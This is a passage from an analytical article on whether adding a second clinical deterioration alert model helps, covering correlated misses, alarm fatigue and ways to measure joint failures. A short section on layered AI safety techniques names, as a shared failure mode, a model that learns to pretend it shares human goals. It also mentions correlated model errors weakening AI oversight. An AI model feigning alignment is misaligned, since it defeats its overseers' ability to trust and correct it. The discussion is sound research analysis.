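The first term represents shared failures, and the second is the chance that two separate failures coincide. In the earlier example, two alert models are each out of service for 1% of the year, or 88 hours.

| Share of outages with a common cause (β) | Hours a year with neither model |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 9.5 |
| 100% | 88 |

If only one outage hour in a hundred is shared, the time with neither model working is nearly double what independence predicts. If 5% are shared, it is about six times the independent figure, and shared outages account for 4.4 of the 5.2 hours. Adding a third model exposed to the same common causes would reduce the total only to 4.4 hours, because it would also fail during the shared outages. Halving the separate outages of both models would reduce the total to 4.6 hours, while halving the shared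 ones would reduce it to 3.0.

The floor matters less when failures are frequent. For two models that each miss 17% of patients, a β of 5% raises the joint miss rate only from 2.9% to 3.5%. Shared causes contribute more joint misses than independent failures do once β passes about 13%, compared with about 1% for the outages. A hospital should therefore worry about small common causes mainly where each model is otherwise very reliable.

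The beta-factor model is useful for planning but crude, because it puts all dependence into one number and leaves out why the failures coincide. A β of 36% would reproduce the 7.3% in the example with atypical patients, even though that example has no shared fault. An engineer who took this β literally might look for a bad cable when the actual problem was a group of patients whom neither model recognises.

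### Why independence is hard to demonstrate

In June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying through volcanic ash. The engines restarted lower down and the crew landed safely. Downer (2009) recounts in *When Failure is an Option* that, because single engine failures were rare, the aviation industry had considered losing all four at once so improbable that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as a faulty instrument.

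Downer criticizes the calculation behind that kind of confidence. If one component has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, two independent ones have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing. Multiplying improves the claimed reliability ten-thousandfold without any further testing. This appeals to regulators because they require figures that no laboratory can confirm directly, such as one failure in a billion hours for an airliner's critical systems.

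The calculation depends on the assumption of independence, and Downer argues that engineers have no satisfactory way to establish it. They could run the two components together and count joint failures, but these are so rare that they would wait far too long to see any. The multiplication was meant to avoid that problem. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reach the same conclusion about separately written programs and add that subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace the experiments.

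Engineers can instead design the components differently, but then they have to decide which differences count. Components with different wiring might still share a power supply or a maintenance crew. Downer describes an airliner on which several engines failed because the same staff had serviced all three and left the same seals out of each. No list of differences is complete, so engineers can't use one to prove that the failure probabilities can be multiplied.

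For alert models, this argument is strong for rare failures but weak for everyday misses. A hospital can't wait for enough simultaneous software failures to estimate their rate, but misses are common. Among 300 deteriorating patients, the two models in the example with atypical patients would jointly miss about 22, compared with about 9 if they were independent. Most hospitals could collect that many cases. An aircraft engineer may have to assume something about joint failures, but a hospital can count joint misses, so it has much less reason to estimate them by multiplying the two models' miss rates.

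### Safety techniques that fail in the same conditions

Researchers have applied the same criticism to the safety of AI systems. Developers increasingly rely on defence in depth, stacking several imperfect protections as in the Swiss cheese model that Hendrycks describes. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Dung and Mai (2026) ask whether those protections would fail under the same conditions.

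In their example, ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, matching Hendrycks's assumption that a layer removes 90% of the risk. The probability that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 1 in 10 if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection.

Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques with seven failure modes, which are conditions that give a technique a real chance of failing. The techniques include training a model on human ratings of its answers, having two models debate in front of a human judge, and altering a model's internal representations. One failure mode is that developers won't accept the expense or lost performance that safety requires. Another is that a model learns early in its development to pretend that it shares human goals. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure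 modes, though with notable variation. They reached this conclusion by argument, without testing any systems, so their comparison identifies which overlaps to investigate but doesn't measure them.

Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with a higher failure rate if its failures correlate less with those of the techniques already in use. The same applies to alert models. Suppose model A misses 10% of ordinary patients and 80% of atypical ones. Adding a second model with the same miss rates leaves 7.3% of patients missed by both. Suppose also that model C misses 30% of patients in both groups. Its sensitivity is 70%, against 83% for the other candidate. A purchasing committee that ranked the two by sensitivity would wrongly reject C, since adding it to A leaves only 5.1% of patients missed by both.

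### How much of the benefit remains

Defenders of redundancy can accept all this and still want a second model. In the example with atypical patients, adding model B lowers the share of missed patients from 17% to 7.3%. Model B catches 57% of the patients model A misses, which is less than the 83% the hospital expected but still a large gain. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the gain disappears only if every patient is either missed by all the models that developers might build or caught by all of them.

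The 27 programs lead to a similar conclusion. An average version failed about 700 times in a million, and an average pair failed together about 13 times (calculated from the published counts). If failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. The assumption was badly wrong, but the second version still removed about 98% of the first one's failures. For groups of three with a majority vote, Knight and Leveson report an average failure rate of 0.00004, compared with 0.0007 for single versions. In the NASA experiment, the corresponding rates were 0.0002 and 0.006. These averages include pairs such as versions 8 and 20, where one version added nothing to the other.

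People on both sides of the argument mostly agree that redundancy improves reliability. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that differently designed versions bring some increase in reliability, but no agreement on how much. Downer calls redundancy an effective engineering tool and criticises the reliability figures calculated from it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend diverse replicas and layered defences for systems that contain machine learning, because they don't believe anyone can give strong assurance for a learned component on its own.

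Too much concern about dependence can also lead to bad decisions. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) discusses a language model that checks a clinician's diagnoses. In its invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases, the model in 7.5%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, so joint errors are 2.1 times as frequent as independence would imply. The paper suggests that a hospital might reject a model when this ratio exceeds 1.2, which would rule this one out. Yet the model is right in 84% of the cases that the clinician gets wrong, compared with 92.5% under independence. The ratio is good evidence against multiplying the error rates, but a poor reason to reject the model. To decide that, the hospital needs to know how many errors the model would catch and how many new ones it would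 introduce.

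## The case that a second alarm costs too much

Most of the errors that a second model adds are false alerts, which someone on the ward has to answer. People who oppose a second model regard the attention of nurses and doctors as the scarce resource. A nurse who checks on a patient who turns out to be fine leaves other patients for a few minutes, and after many such trips may stop hurrying. If responses to true alerts also slow down, a hospital with two models could help fewer deteriorating patients than a hospital with one, even though it flags more of them.

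### The false alerts NEWS would add to eCART

In the Yale New Haven data, 346,233 stays had no deterioration. eCART at its threshold of 97 alerted in 33,971 of them, and NEWS at 7 points alerted in 40,253. All figures below for the two scores combined are calculated from the counts that Edelson and colleagues give for each score.

If the false alerts were statistically independent, both scores would alert falsely in about 3,950 stays (33,971 × 40,253 ÷ 346,233). The either-model rule would then produce about 70,300 false alerts, twice as many as eCART alone. If the misses were also independent, the either-model rule would lower positive predictive value from eCART's 27% to 18%. The both-models rule would raise it to about 68% but catch only about 8,560 deteriorations, roughly half of the total.

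Real false alerts almost certainly overlap more than this. A patient with chronic lung disease who always breathes fast can exceed both models' thresholds without deteriorating. With more overlap, NEWS adds fewer false alerts to eCART's, but requiring both models to alert also filters out fewer. The rows marked "overlap" in the table assume, for illustration, that NEWS misses 70% of the deteriorations eCART misses and repeats half of eCART's false alerts.

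| Arrangement | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART at 97 | 46,682 | 12,711 | 33,971 | 27% |
| eCART at 94 | 73,761 | 13,989 | 59,772 | 19% |
| Either-model rule, independent | 85,700 | 15,400 | 70,300 | 18% |
| Either-model rule, overlap | 71,100 | 13,900 | 57,200 | 20% |
| Both-models rule, independent | 12,500 | 8,560 | 3,950 | 68% |
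| Both-models rule, overlap | 27,000 | 10,000 | 17,000 | 37% |

The alerts that NEWS adds are false much more often than the averages in the last column suggest. For each extra deterioration it catches, the hospital gets about 14 more false alerts under independence and about 19 in the overlap example.

Averaged over the study's four years and eight months, eCART alone would flag about four patients a day at an average campus, and the pair would flag six or seven. That load seems manageable, but these counts include each stay only once, while a live score can pass its threshold several times in the same patient. Some of the "false" alerts may also have been useful. Rapid response nurses at four of the seven campuses received mobile alerts during the study, and a patient they treated early enough to prevent a deterioration would count as a false alert.

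### Lowering the first model's threshold instead

Instead of adding NEWS, the hospital could lower eCART's threshold from 97 to 94, where it would miss 2,704 deteriorations (16.2% of the total). Keeping eCART at 97 and adding NEWS would catch more only if the number of deteriorations that both models miss is below 2,704.

For the pair to catch as many deteriorating patients as eCART at 94 without alerting in more stays, the two scores would have to share at least 14,452 false alerts, or 43% of eCART's. If their false alerts were independent, they would share only 12%. NEWS would therefore have to repeat many of eCART's false alerts while still catching many of the deteriorating patients eCART misses. That is hard because the vital signs used by both scores increase the overlap in misses as well as in false alerts.

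In the overlap example, the pair catches 83 fewer deteriorations than eCART at 94 and alerts in about 2,600 fewer stays, which is close to a tie. If the two models were independent, the pair would do better, catching 1,400 more deteriorations with 11,900 more alerts. If the true overlap is close to the example, eCART at the lower threshold is the better choice, because the hospital doesn't have to maintain a second system or teach staff a second score.

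For a hospital that starts with NEWS, the comparison instead favors adding a second model. Lowering the NEWS threshold from 7 to 5 raises the number of stays with an alert from 51,491 to 115,301 and catches 14,055 deteriorations. Adding eCART at 97 to NEWS at 7 would produce alerts in at most 98,173 stays, the total if the two scores never flagged the same patient. In the overlap example, this pairing catches 149 fewer deteriorations than NEWS at 5, with about 44,000 fewer alerts. Replacing NEWS with eCART at 94 would do about as well as running both. The objection to a second alarm is therefore strong mainly when a hospital adds a weaker model to a stronger one.

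### What studies of alarm fatigue measured

When many alarms need no action, staff answer later ones more slowly or not at all, an effect called alarm fatigue. Most research on it concerns bedside monitors, which sound when a reading such as heart rate crosses a limit.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, noted that there was little empirical evidence of alarm fatigue in hospitals. They filmed nurses at a children's hospital and timed their responses to alarms that went off when no clinician was in the room. They grouped the alarms by how many needless ones the same patient had set off in the previous two hours: fewer than 30, 30 to 79, or at least 80. Nurses who had faced more needless alarms took longer to respond. The needless alarms may not have caused the delay, since a shift with many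 alarms may also be busy for other reasons.

A larger video study by the same group found a mean response time of over 10 minutes, with fewer than 1% of alarms needing action, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a summary from the US government's patient safety site. But nurses answered alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for the rest, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, so they were evidently prioritizing the alarms sensibly. Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of the shift.

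The researchers suggested that long-term exposure to needless alarms may matter more than exposure over the past few hours. If so, the harm from a second alert model would build up over months, and a four-week pilot would probably underestimate it.

An unanswered alarm is not always a failure, either. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) reports that nurses in a general pediatric unit did not respond to 67% of monitor alarms, often because they saw no need for further assessment. But in one study covered by the review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure fell.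 Someone had silenced the alarm, so staff noticed late, and the patient survived but recovered poorly. Such accounts show that missed alarms do harm patients, but they don't show how often this happens.

These findings are hard to apply to alert models because the scale is so different. Devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, while eCART and NEWS together would flag six or seven patients a day on a whole campus. The monitor studies give good reason to think that people stop answering alarms that are nearly always false, but they don't show how many alert-model messages clinicians on a ward can handle.

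### How clinicians answered a sepsis alert

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learned sepsis alert at five Johns Hopkins hospitals, is a closer match. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) covers two years of its use. TREWS flagged 31,591 of 469,419 patient encounters and caught 82% of the sepsis cases. For each alert, the researchers checked whether a physician or advanced practice provider had recorded a judgement on whether the patient had sepsis.

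Clinicians can still respond to an alert that is usually wrong. They evaluated 53% of TREWS alerts within one hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, but only about half of the confirmed patients met the study's own criteria for sepsis. By those criteria, about 25% of all TREWS alerts were true (calculated), close to eCART's 27%.

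Several features of TREWS limited its demands on clinicians. It showed an icon in the patient list instead of paging anyone, and a nurse could screen an alert before passing it on. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a study of clinicians' experiences with the system, the deployed version also alerted only after a sign of organ dysfunction, because clinicians had asked for that. By contrast, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in 2023, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, which attributes this to alert fatigue and workflow as much as to the model. Acknowledging an alert is different from recording an evaluation, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between the two systems.

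Henry and colleagues also tested whether clinicians answered more slowly when they had more alerts, using 3,775 sepsis patients who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within a day after it. Clinicians evaluated 80% of these patients' alerts within three hours. They were 6% less likely to do so (95% confidence interval 4% to 9%) when the unit had received more alerts than usual in the past 24 hours. A heavier load was not clearly linked to wrongly dismissing a true alert. Clinicians who had evaluated another TREWS alert in the past 30 days were 22% more likely to respond in time. Seeing alerts regularly may therefore help clinicians respond as well as tire them, but the same pattern could appear if staff who like the tool use it more often and respond faster.

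When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than for other alerts. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review that covers the outcome study of TREWS, reports that adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). Nobody assigned the response times at random, so this too is an association. Clinicians more often dismissed true alerts in patients with severe acute illness, who are more likely to die anyway. The researchers adjusted for recorded severity, but they couldn't adjust for how ill a patient looked. Henry, her co-author Suchi Saria and Johns Hopkins also receive revenue from the company that licenses TREWS.

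If the association is causal, it is evidence for the critics as much as for the supporters. The benefit would come from clinicians answering quickly, so a second model that slows their answers would reduce that benefit.

Broader reviews suggest that alerts also benefit patients. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found a 19% lower risk of death across 18 studies where hospitals used sepsis alerts. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* pooled 36 studies and found a 29% reduction, both overall and on wards, though only six of the studies were randomized. In a randomized trial in Thailand, described in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learned alert, compared with about 60% without it. All of these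 studies compare an alert with usual care, so none measures the effect of adding a second alert.

### How far responses can fall before the gain is gone

From the Yale New Haven counts, we can calculate how far the rate of timely responses could fall before the pair helped fewer patients than eCART alone. Suppose clinicians respond in time to 80% of eCART's true alerts. eCART alone would then bring timely help to about 10,170 deteriorating patients. In the overlap example, the pair flags about 13,900, so it helps more patients as long as clinicians respond in time to more than 73% of those flagged.

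If the extra alerts reduced timely responses by 6%, as a busy day did for TREWS, the response rate would be about 75%. Using both models would still lead to timely responses for roughly 290 more patients than eCART alone over nearly five years. This small margin depends on a hypothetical overlap between the models and on the 6% figure, which comes from a different alert. If NEWS caught only 15% of the patients whom eCART misses, the same 6% reduction would more than cancel the gain. If the two models missed patients independently, using both would still be better with a reduction of up to 17%.

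The calculation assumes that response rates fall equally for all alerts. Staff may instead learn to trust eCART and ignore NEWS, in which case the hospital would lose and gain little. The calculation also leaves out what nurses would otherwise have done with the time they spend on alerts.

### A hospital that calls at the first abnormal sign

Some hospitals call a team far more readily than they would under NEWS, without appearing to make too many needless visits. The Lovell Federal Health Care Center in North Chicago uses a list of 14 single early warning signs (SEWS), including a general concern about the patient. A nurse can call if any one sign is present, and an intensive care nurse and resident reach the bedside within 10 minutes. In *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025) calculated what the patients'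 NEWS scores would have been in 182 such calls.

Only 10 of the 182 patients (5.5%) would have reached 7 points on NEWS, and 158 (87%) would have scored 4 or lower, which counts as low risk. Yet 122 of the 182 (67%) moved to a higher level of care. Of the 58 who went to intensive care, 46 were in the low-risk group. Nearly half of the signs that prompted calls have no counterpart in NEWS.

These results suggest that a second way to call a clinician can find patients whom NEWS rates as safe, and that most of the resulting visits needn't be wasted. They can't support the article's claim that SEWS outperformed NEWS, because Gazmuri and colleagues studied only patients for whom SEWS had already led to a call. A patient with 9 NEWS points and no SEWS call couldn't appear in the data. The researchers assigned NEWS points for the sign that prompted the call, and if they left out the patient's other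 vital signs, the totals are too low. Another 57 of the 122 transfers were to the emergency department for evaluation, mostly from the center's nursing home.

Gazmuri and colleagues also credit SEWS with a low rate of cardiac arrests, 0.8 per 1,000 admissions, compared with 1.4 to 11.8 at other veterans' hospitals. That rate is based on three arrests at a center where they built the system, and there was no control group. The workload was also light, at about one call every two days. Gazmuri and colleagues accept that a hospital with more patients and fewer critical care staff might struggle to do the same.

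### Suppressing, merging and ranking the alerts

Supporters of a second model reply that a hospital can keep the extra detections and reduce the burden of alerts, for example by suppressing repeats. In *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure*, Hyland, Faltys and colleagues (2019) built an intensive care model that recalculates a patient's risk every five minutes. An alarm based only on a risk threshold could sound at every update, so they silenced the model for 30 minutes after each alarm, ending the silence early if the patient went into circulatory failure and recovered. On stored records, the system still predicted 90% of circulatory failures.

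On a ward where nurses take vital signs every six hours, silencing repeat alerts for 30 minutes would remove few of them. The silence would have to last for most of a shift, and a patient who got worse during that time would trigger no new alert. A hospital could let a much higher score override the silence, but this would let through some of the repeats it wanted to avoid. Suppression also would not lower the totals in the table, which already count each stay only once, as if every repeat had been suppressed.

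Merging both outputs into one message removes the duplicates when both models flag the same patient. In the overlap example, eCART and NEWS flag a total of 98,200 stays when counted separately, and merging reduces that to 71,100. If their flags were independent, merging would reduce it only to 85,700. The merged message can also name which model or models alerted, so staff can still see when the two disagree. But both models then depend on one messaging program, and if it crashes, neither model's alerts reach staff. Unless each model can still send its own messages when that program is down, the hospital loses some of the protection against outages that was one reason to have two models.

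A model can also leave some patients unclassified. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (Singla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a sepsis model that, to reduce needless alarms, returns "indeterminate" for some patients. If those patients mostly have unusual records, the hospital loses alerts for the people a second model should find.

Tiered response is the most far-reaching option, because it changes what staff do after an alert. Suppose the rapid response team comes when both models alert, and a nurse repeats the vital signs when only one does. In the overlap example, the team would get 27,000 calls, of which 37% are true, and nurses would get 44,100 requests, of which 9% are true. But the lower tier would include about 2,670 deteriorating patients for whom eCART alone would have called the team, so adding a second model would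 weaken the response to them.

A hospital avoids that loss if every eCART alert still calls the team and only alerts from NEWS alone go to the lower tier. In the overlap example, that tier holds about 24,500 stays and 1,195 deteriorations, or one in 20. The Veterans Health Administration's version of NEWS, which Gazmuri and colleagues reproduce, already has a suitable response for patients with 5 or 6 points: vital signs every two hours for three rounds, and a message to the patient's clinician. Fresh readings would also give eCART another chance to alert. The extra work is about six sets of vital signs a day per campus. Patients whom only NEWS has found would get help more slowly than if every alert called the team, and if nurses skip the extra rounds on a busy night, those patients are no better off than with eCART alone.

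## How often two models miss the same patients, and how to measure it

The case for adding NEWS to eCART depends on how many of the patients missed by eCART are also missed by NEWS. A hospital can find out by running both models on the same patients and comparing their alerts patient by patient.

### The paired table

The results go into a paired table, which covers only patients who deteriorated. This is the table for the invented models A and B.

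| | Model B caught | Model B missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A caught | 19 | 11 | 30 |
| Model A missed | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The joint miss rate is 14 out of 50, or 28%. If the two models' misses were independent, the expected joint rate would be the product of their individual miss rates, 40% × 50% = 20%. The ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate is 28% ÷ 20% = 1.4. A ratio above 1 means the models share more misses than chance predicts. The ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the larger miss rate, which is 2.0 for this pair.

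The correlation coefficient is 0 when the misses are statistically independent and positive when they tend to coincide:

correlation = (both caught × neither caught − only A caught × only B caught) ÷ √(A caught × A missed × B caught × B missed)

For models A and B, that is (19 × 14 − 11 × 6) ÷ √(30 × 20 × 25 × 25), or 0.33. This measure has a ceiling too. If B missed all 20 patients that A misses, the coefficient would be 0.82 rather than 1, because B would still miss five others.

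For a hospital that already runs model A, the most useful figure is the chance that B also misses a patient A missed. Here it is 70% (14 of 20), so adding B would catch the other 6 patients. For a hospital that already runs B, the figure is 56% (14 of 25), so adding A would catch the other 11.

### Why overall agreement hides joint misses

A vendor might instead report how often two models agree. Alert models agree about most patients because most patients stay well and neither model alerts. The next table changes only the number of joint misses among the 1,000 invented patients, with the sensitivities and false alerts of A and B held fixed.

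| Joint misses among 50 deteriorations | Ratio to independence | Correlation | Share of A's misses that B also misses | Agreement across all 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.82 | 0% | 85.5% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 50% | 87.5% |
| 14 | 1.4 | 0.33 | 70% | 88.3% |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.82 | 100% | 89.5% |

Agreement differs by only four percentage points between the best possible pair and the worst.

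Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a related problem with language models. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. A measure called error consistency corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond what the two accuracies predict and divides it by the most that was possible:

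error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

That correction isn't enough for alert models. Across all 1,000 patients, models A and B have an error consistency of 0.41. It would be 0.37 if they had 10 joint misses and 0.47 if they had 20. Shared false alerts outnumber joint misses and largely determine the result. Restricting the table to patients who deteriorated avoids this problem, and the hospital can count shared false alerts in a separate table.

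Agreement is also a poor measure of shared misses when a study has no independent diagnosis to check it against. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* compares two versions of an organ-failure score in 74,615 patients with suspected infection. The versions agreed on 89.6%, with 45.2% positive on both and 44.5% negative on both. But doctors use this score to diagnose sepsis, so we can't tell from the 44.5% how many septic patients both versions missed.

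### Counting patients or counting predictions

Results for an alert model depend on whether a study counts patients or individual predictions, as Wong and colleagues' figures for version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model showed. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared both ways of counting for the same model, using 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 of them with sepsis, at three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area.

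The AUC measures performance as the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen case with sepsis a higher score than one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The model's AUC was 0.86 when each stay counted once and 0.62 when predictions throughout the stay were counted.

Tuttle and colleagues got the higher figure by taking each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score of the whole stay. They got the lower one by taking the highest score of the past two hours at each hour of the stay and checking whether sepsis began in the next eight. They argue that the patient-level method overstates the model's performance because it uses the time of onset to choose which score to evaluate, and nobody at the bedside knows that time. It also leaves out false alerts for septic patients outside those eight hours. Patients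 without sepsis had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alert.

The gap is sometimes narrower. Tuttle and colleagues cite a test in four hospital systems in which the AUCs were 0.82 to 0.92 per stay and 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction.

The number of joint misses also depends on whether we count patients or hours. Suppose a patient deteriorates at 8 p.m., model A was above its threshold from 9 a.m. to noon, and model B was above its threshold from 3 p.m. to 6 p.m. If we count by patient, both models caught her. If we count by hour from 8 a.m., each model missed her in nine of the 12 hours, and both missed her in six. A hospital can count patients to find out whether either model called a clinician, and count the alerts that staff receive to estimate workload.

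Many hospitals silence a patient's alerts for some hours after staff judge one to be false. When Tuttle and colleagues muted alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suspect that early false alerts silenced later ones that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. A mute shared by two models could cause joint misses that wouldn't show up in either model's scores. If a nurse dismisses model A's false alert at noon and this also silences model B, B's correct alert at 4 p.m. reaches nobody. Each model therefore needs its own mute, and the paired table should record alerts that reached staff rather than scores that passed a threshold.

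### Setting the time limits of a miss

Counting joint misses also requires a time window before the deterioration in which an alert counts as a catch. If the window includes any earlier alert, as in the Yale New Haven counts, some catches will be alerts that had nothing to do with the deterioration. But a window of only the last hour would count a useful early alert as a miss.

*Wireless monitoring and real-time adaptive predictive indicator of deterioration* compares two ways of detecting deterioration in children with heart disease, a pediatric early warning score and a computed index called RAPID, across 36 deteriorations. The maximum number of misses they could have shared depended on the time window. With a 24-hour window, the score missed 7 and the index missed 8, so they could have shared up to 7. With a 72-hour window, the score missed 5 and the index missed 1, so they could have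 shared at most 1. The separate totals don't show how many misses the two systems shared.

Models that recalculate at different intervals also need their scores matched in time. Edelson and colleagues paired each new score from the Epic Deterioration Index, which updated most often, with the latest value of each of their other five scores. *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration* divides the day into four-hour intervals instead. The University of Michigan's M-CURES index produces a score only every four hours, so the study compares it with the highest Epic score in each interval. Taking the highest score suits the either-model rule because a single threshold crossing is enough to call a clinician.

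The window for counting an alert can end when treatment starts instead of at the deterioration, because an alert about a patient whom a doctor is already treating would add little. *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* uses one model to score patients at triage and another to score them during the rest of the visit, and counts the earlier positive prediction as the pair's alert. The study then checks whether that alert came before the first order for intravenous antibiotics, or whether clinicians had ordered none in the first 12 hours.

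A ward could define a joint miss as a patient who deteriorated without an alert from either model reaching staff between 24 hours and one hour beforehand. Under this definition, an alert 20 minutes before a transfer would be too late. Another hospital might choose different limits, but it should set them before seeing the results, since a vendor could otherwise pick the window that makes its model look best.

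### Published paired tables

No published study appears to include a paired table for two alert models on the same ward. Studies that run several models on the same patients, such as those by Edelson and colleagues and by Churpek and colleagues, report each model's results separately. Researchers also tend to judge models by the AUC, which evaluates one model at a time. It was the primary measure in all 34 studies in the review *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*. Teams that have both models' scores could fill in the table without collecting new data.

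The closest published tables compare an AI product with radiologists. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 454 women who had survived breast cancer and then developed it in the other breast. Ultrasound, MRI and other examinations revealed the cancers that radiologists missed on the mammogram, so the study could also count the cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed.

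The other tables concern bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on 3,902 scans from a Stockholm hospital and confirmed 176 bleeds. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* compares one of those products, Aidoc, with radiology reports on 4,946 scans from 18 hospitals. The Stockholm row below compares Aidoc with the radiologist who first read the scan. Its cells and the last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

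| Cases | Both caught | Only AI caught | Only radiologists caught | Neither caught | Ratio to independence | Share of radiologists' misses that AI also missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 breast cancers | 205 | 66 | 38 | 145 | 1.7 | 69% |
| 176 bleeds, Stockholm | 142 | 17 | 10 | 7 or more | 3.0 or more | 29% or more |
| 267 known bleeds, 18 hospitals | 205 | 29 | 33 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

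In both tables with a count in every cell, the AI was more likely to miss a case if the radiologists had missed it. The breast cancer software missed 40% of all the cancers but 69% of those the radiologists missed. Aidoc missed 10% of the Stockholm bleeds but 29% of those the first reader missed.

A hospital that compared only the ratios would choose the wrong pair. The Stockholm ratio is higher, but Aidoc would have caught 17 of the first reader's 24 misses, while the breast cancer software caught only 66 of the radiologists' 211. The Stockholm ratio could reach 3.0 only because each reader missed so few cases, whereas the breast cancer ratio couldn't have gone above 2.2.

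The "neither" cell is hard to fill in for brain scans. In Stockholm, nobody checked the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three products had called negative. If just seven of them showed a bleed, the number that Aidoc and the first reader both missed would double. In the study of 18 hospitals, a neuroradiologist reviewed only the scans on which Aidoc and the report disagreed. Assuming that the two miss bleeds independently gives an estimate of about five shared misses (33 × 29 ÷ 205), but a paired table should test that assumption.

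Missed patients are easier to count on wards, because the hospital records a death or a transfer to intensive care whether or not a model alerted. Missed sepsis is harder to count. Tuttle and colleagues counted sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so a case that the model did not flag and clinicians did not suspect would not appear in the data.

The Stockholm scans also provide rare direct evidence of two AI products missing the same cases. Of the 24 bleeds that the first reader missed, one of the two anonymous products caught 3. The other caught either 3 or 6, as Järlevi and colleagues report both numbers. Even if it caught 6, both products must have missed at least 15 of the same 24 bleeds. They missed 39% and 36% of all bleeds, so if their misses were independent, they would share only about three of those 24. The group is small and limited to bleeds that were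 hard for a person, and the two products were much less accurate than Aidoc.

### Cases that are hard for radiologists and AI

The more cases vary in difficulty, the more often both models miss the same patient, as Eckhardt and Lee's variance formula predicts. Mammography studies give some idea of how large that variation is. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) tested two AI models on 729 cancers from an Australian screening program in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Experts who reviewed earlier mammograms judged that the program had missed a visible cancer in about a quarter of the cases.

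Both models found a smaller share of the cancers that radiologists had missed than of the others. GMIC found 83% of the missed cancers and 90% of the others, while GLAM found 80% and 87%. Small size didn't fully explain the difference, because both models did better on the group of smallest cancers than on the missed ones.

A difference this modest would produce few extra joint misses. If the two models' misses were independent within each group of cancers, about 1.9% of all cancers would be missed by both models, compared with 1.8% from multiplying their overall miss rates (calculated). Any larger overlap would have to come from other shared weaknesses, which is quite possible because GLAM extends GMIC's design and developers first trained both on the same New York mammograms.

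*AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening* found a much larger difference. Its program located 47% of the cancers that one of two radiologists had missed, but 89% of those that both had found (the second figure is calculated). The missed group had only 15 cancers, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

These results make it likely that some deteriorating patients are also hard for every alert model to detect, but the percentages don't apply to wards. A radiologist and a program analyze the same image in very different ways, so two alert models that rely on the same vital signs could easily have more misses in common.

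### Evidence from language models

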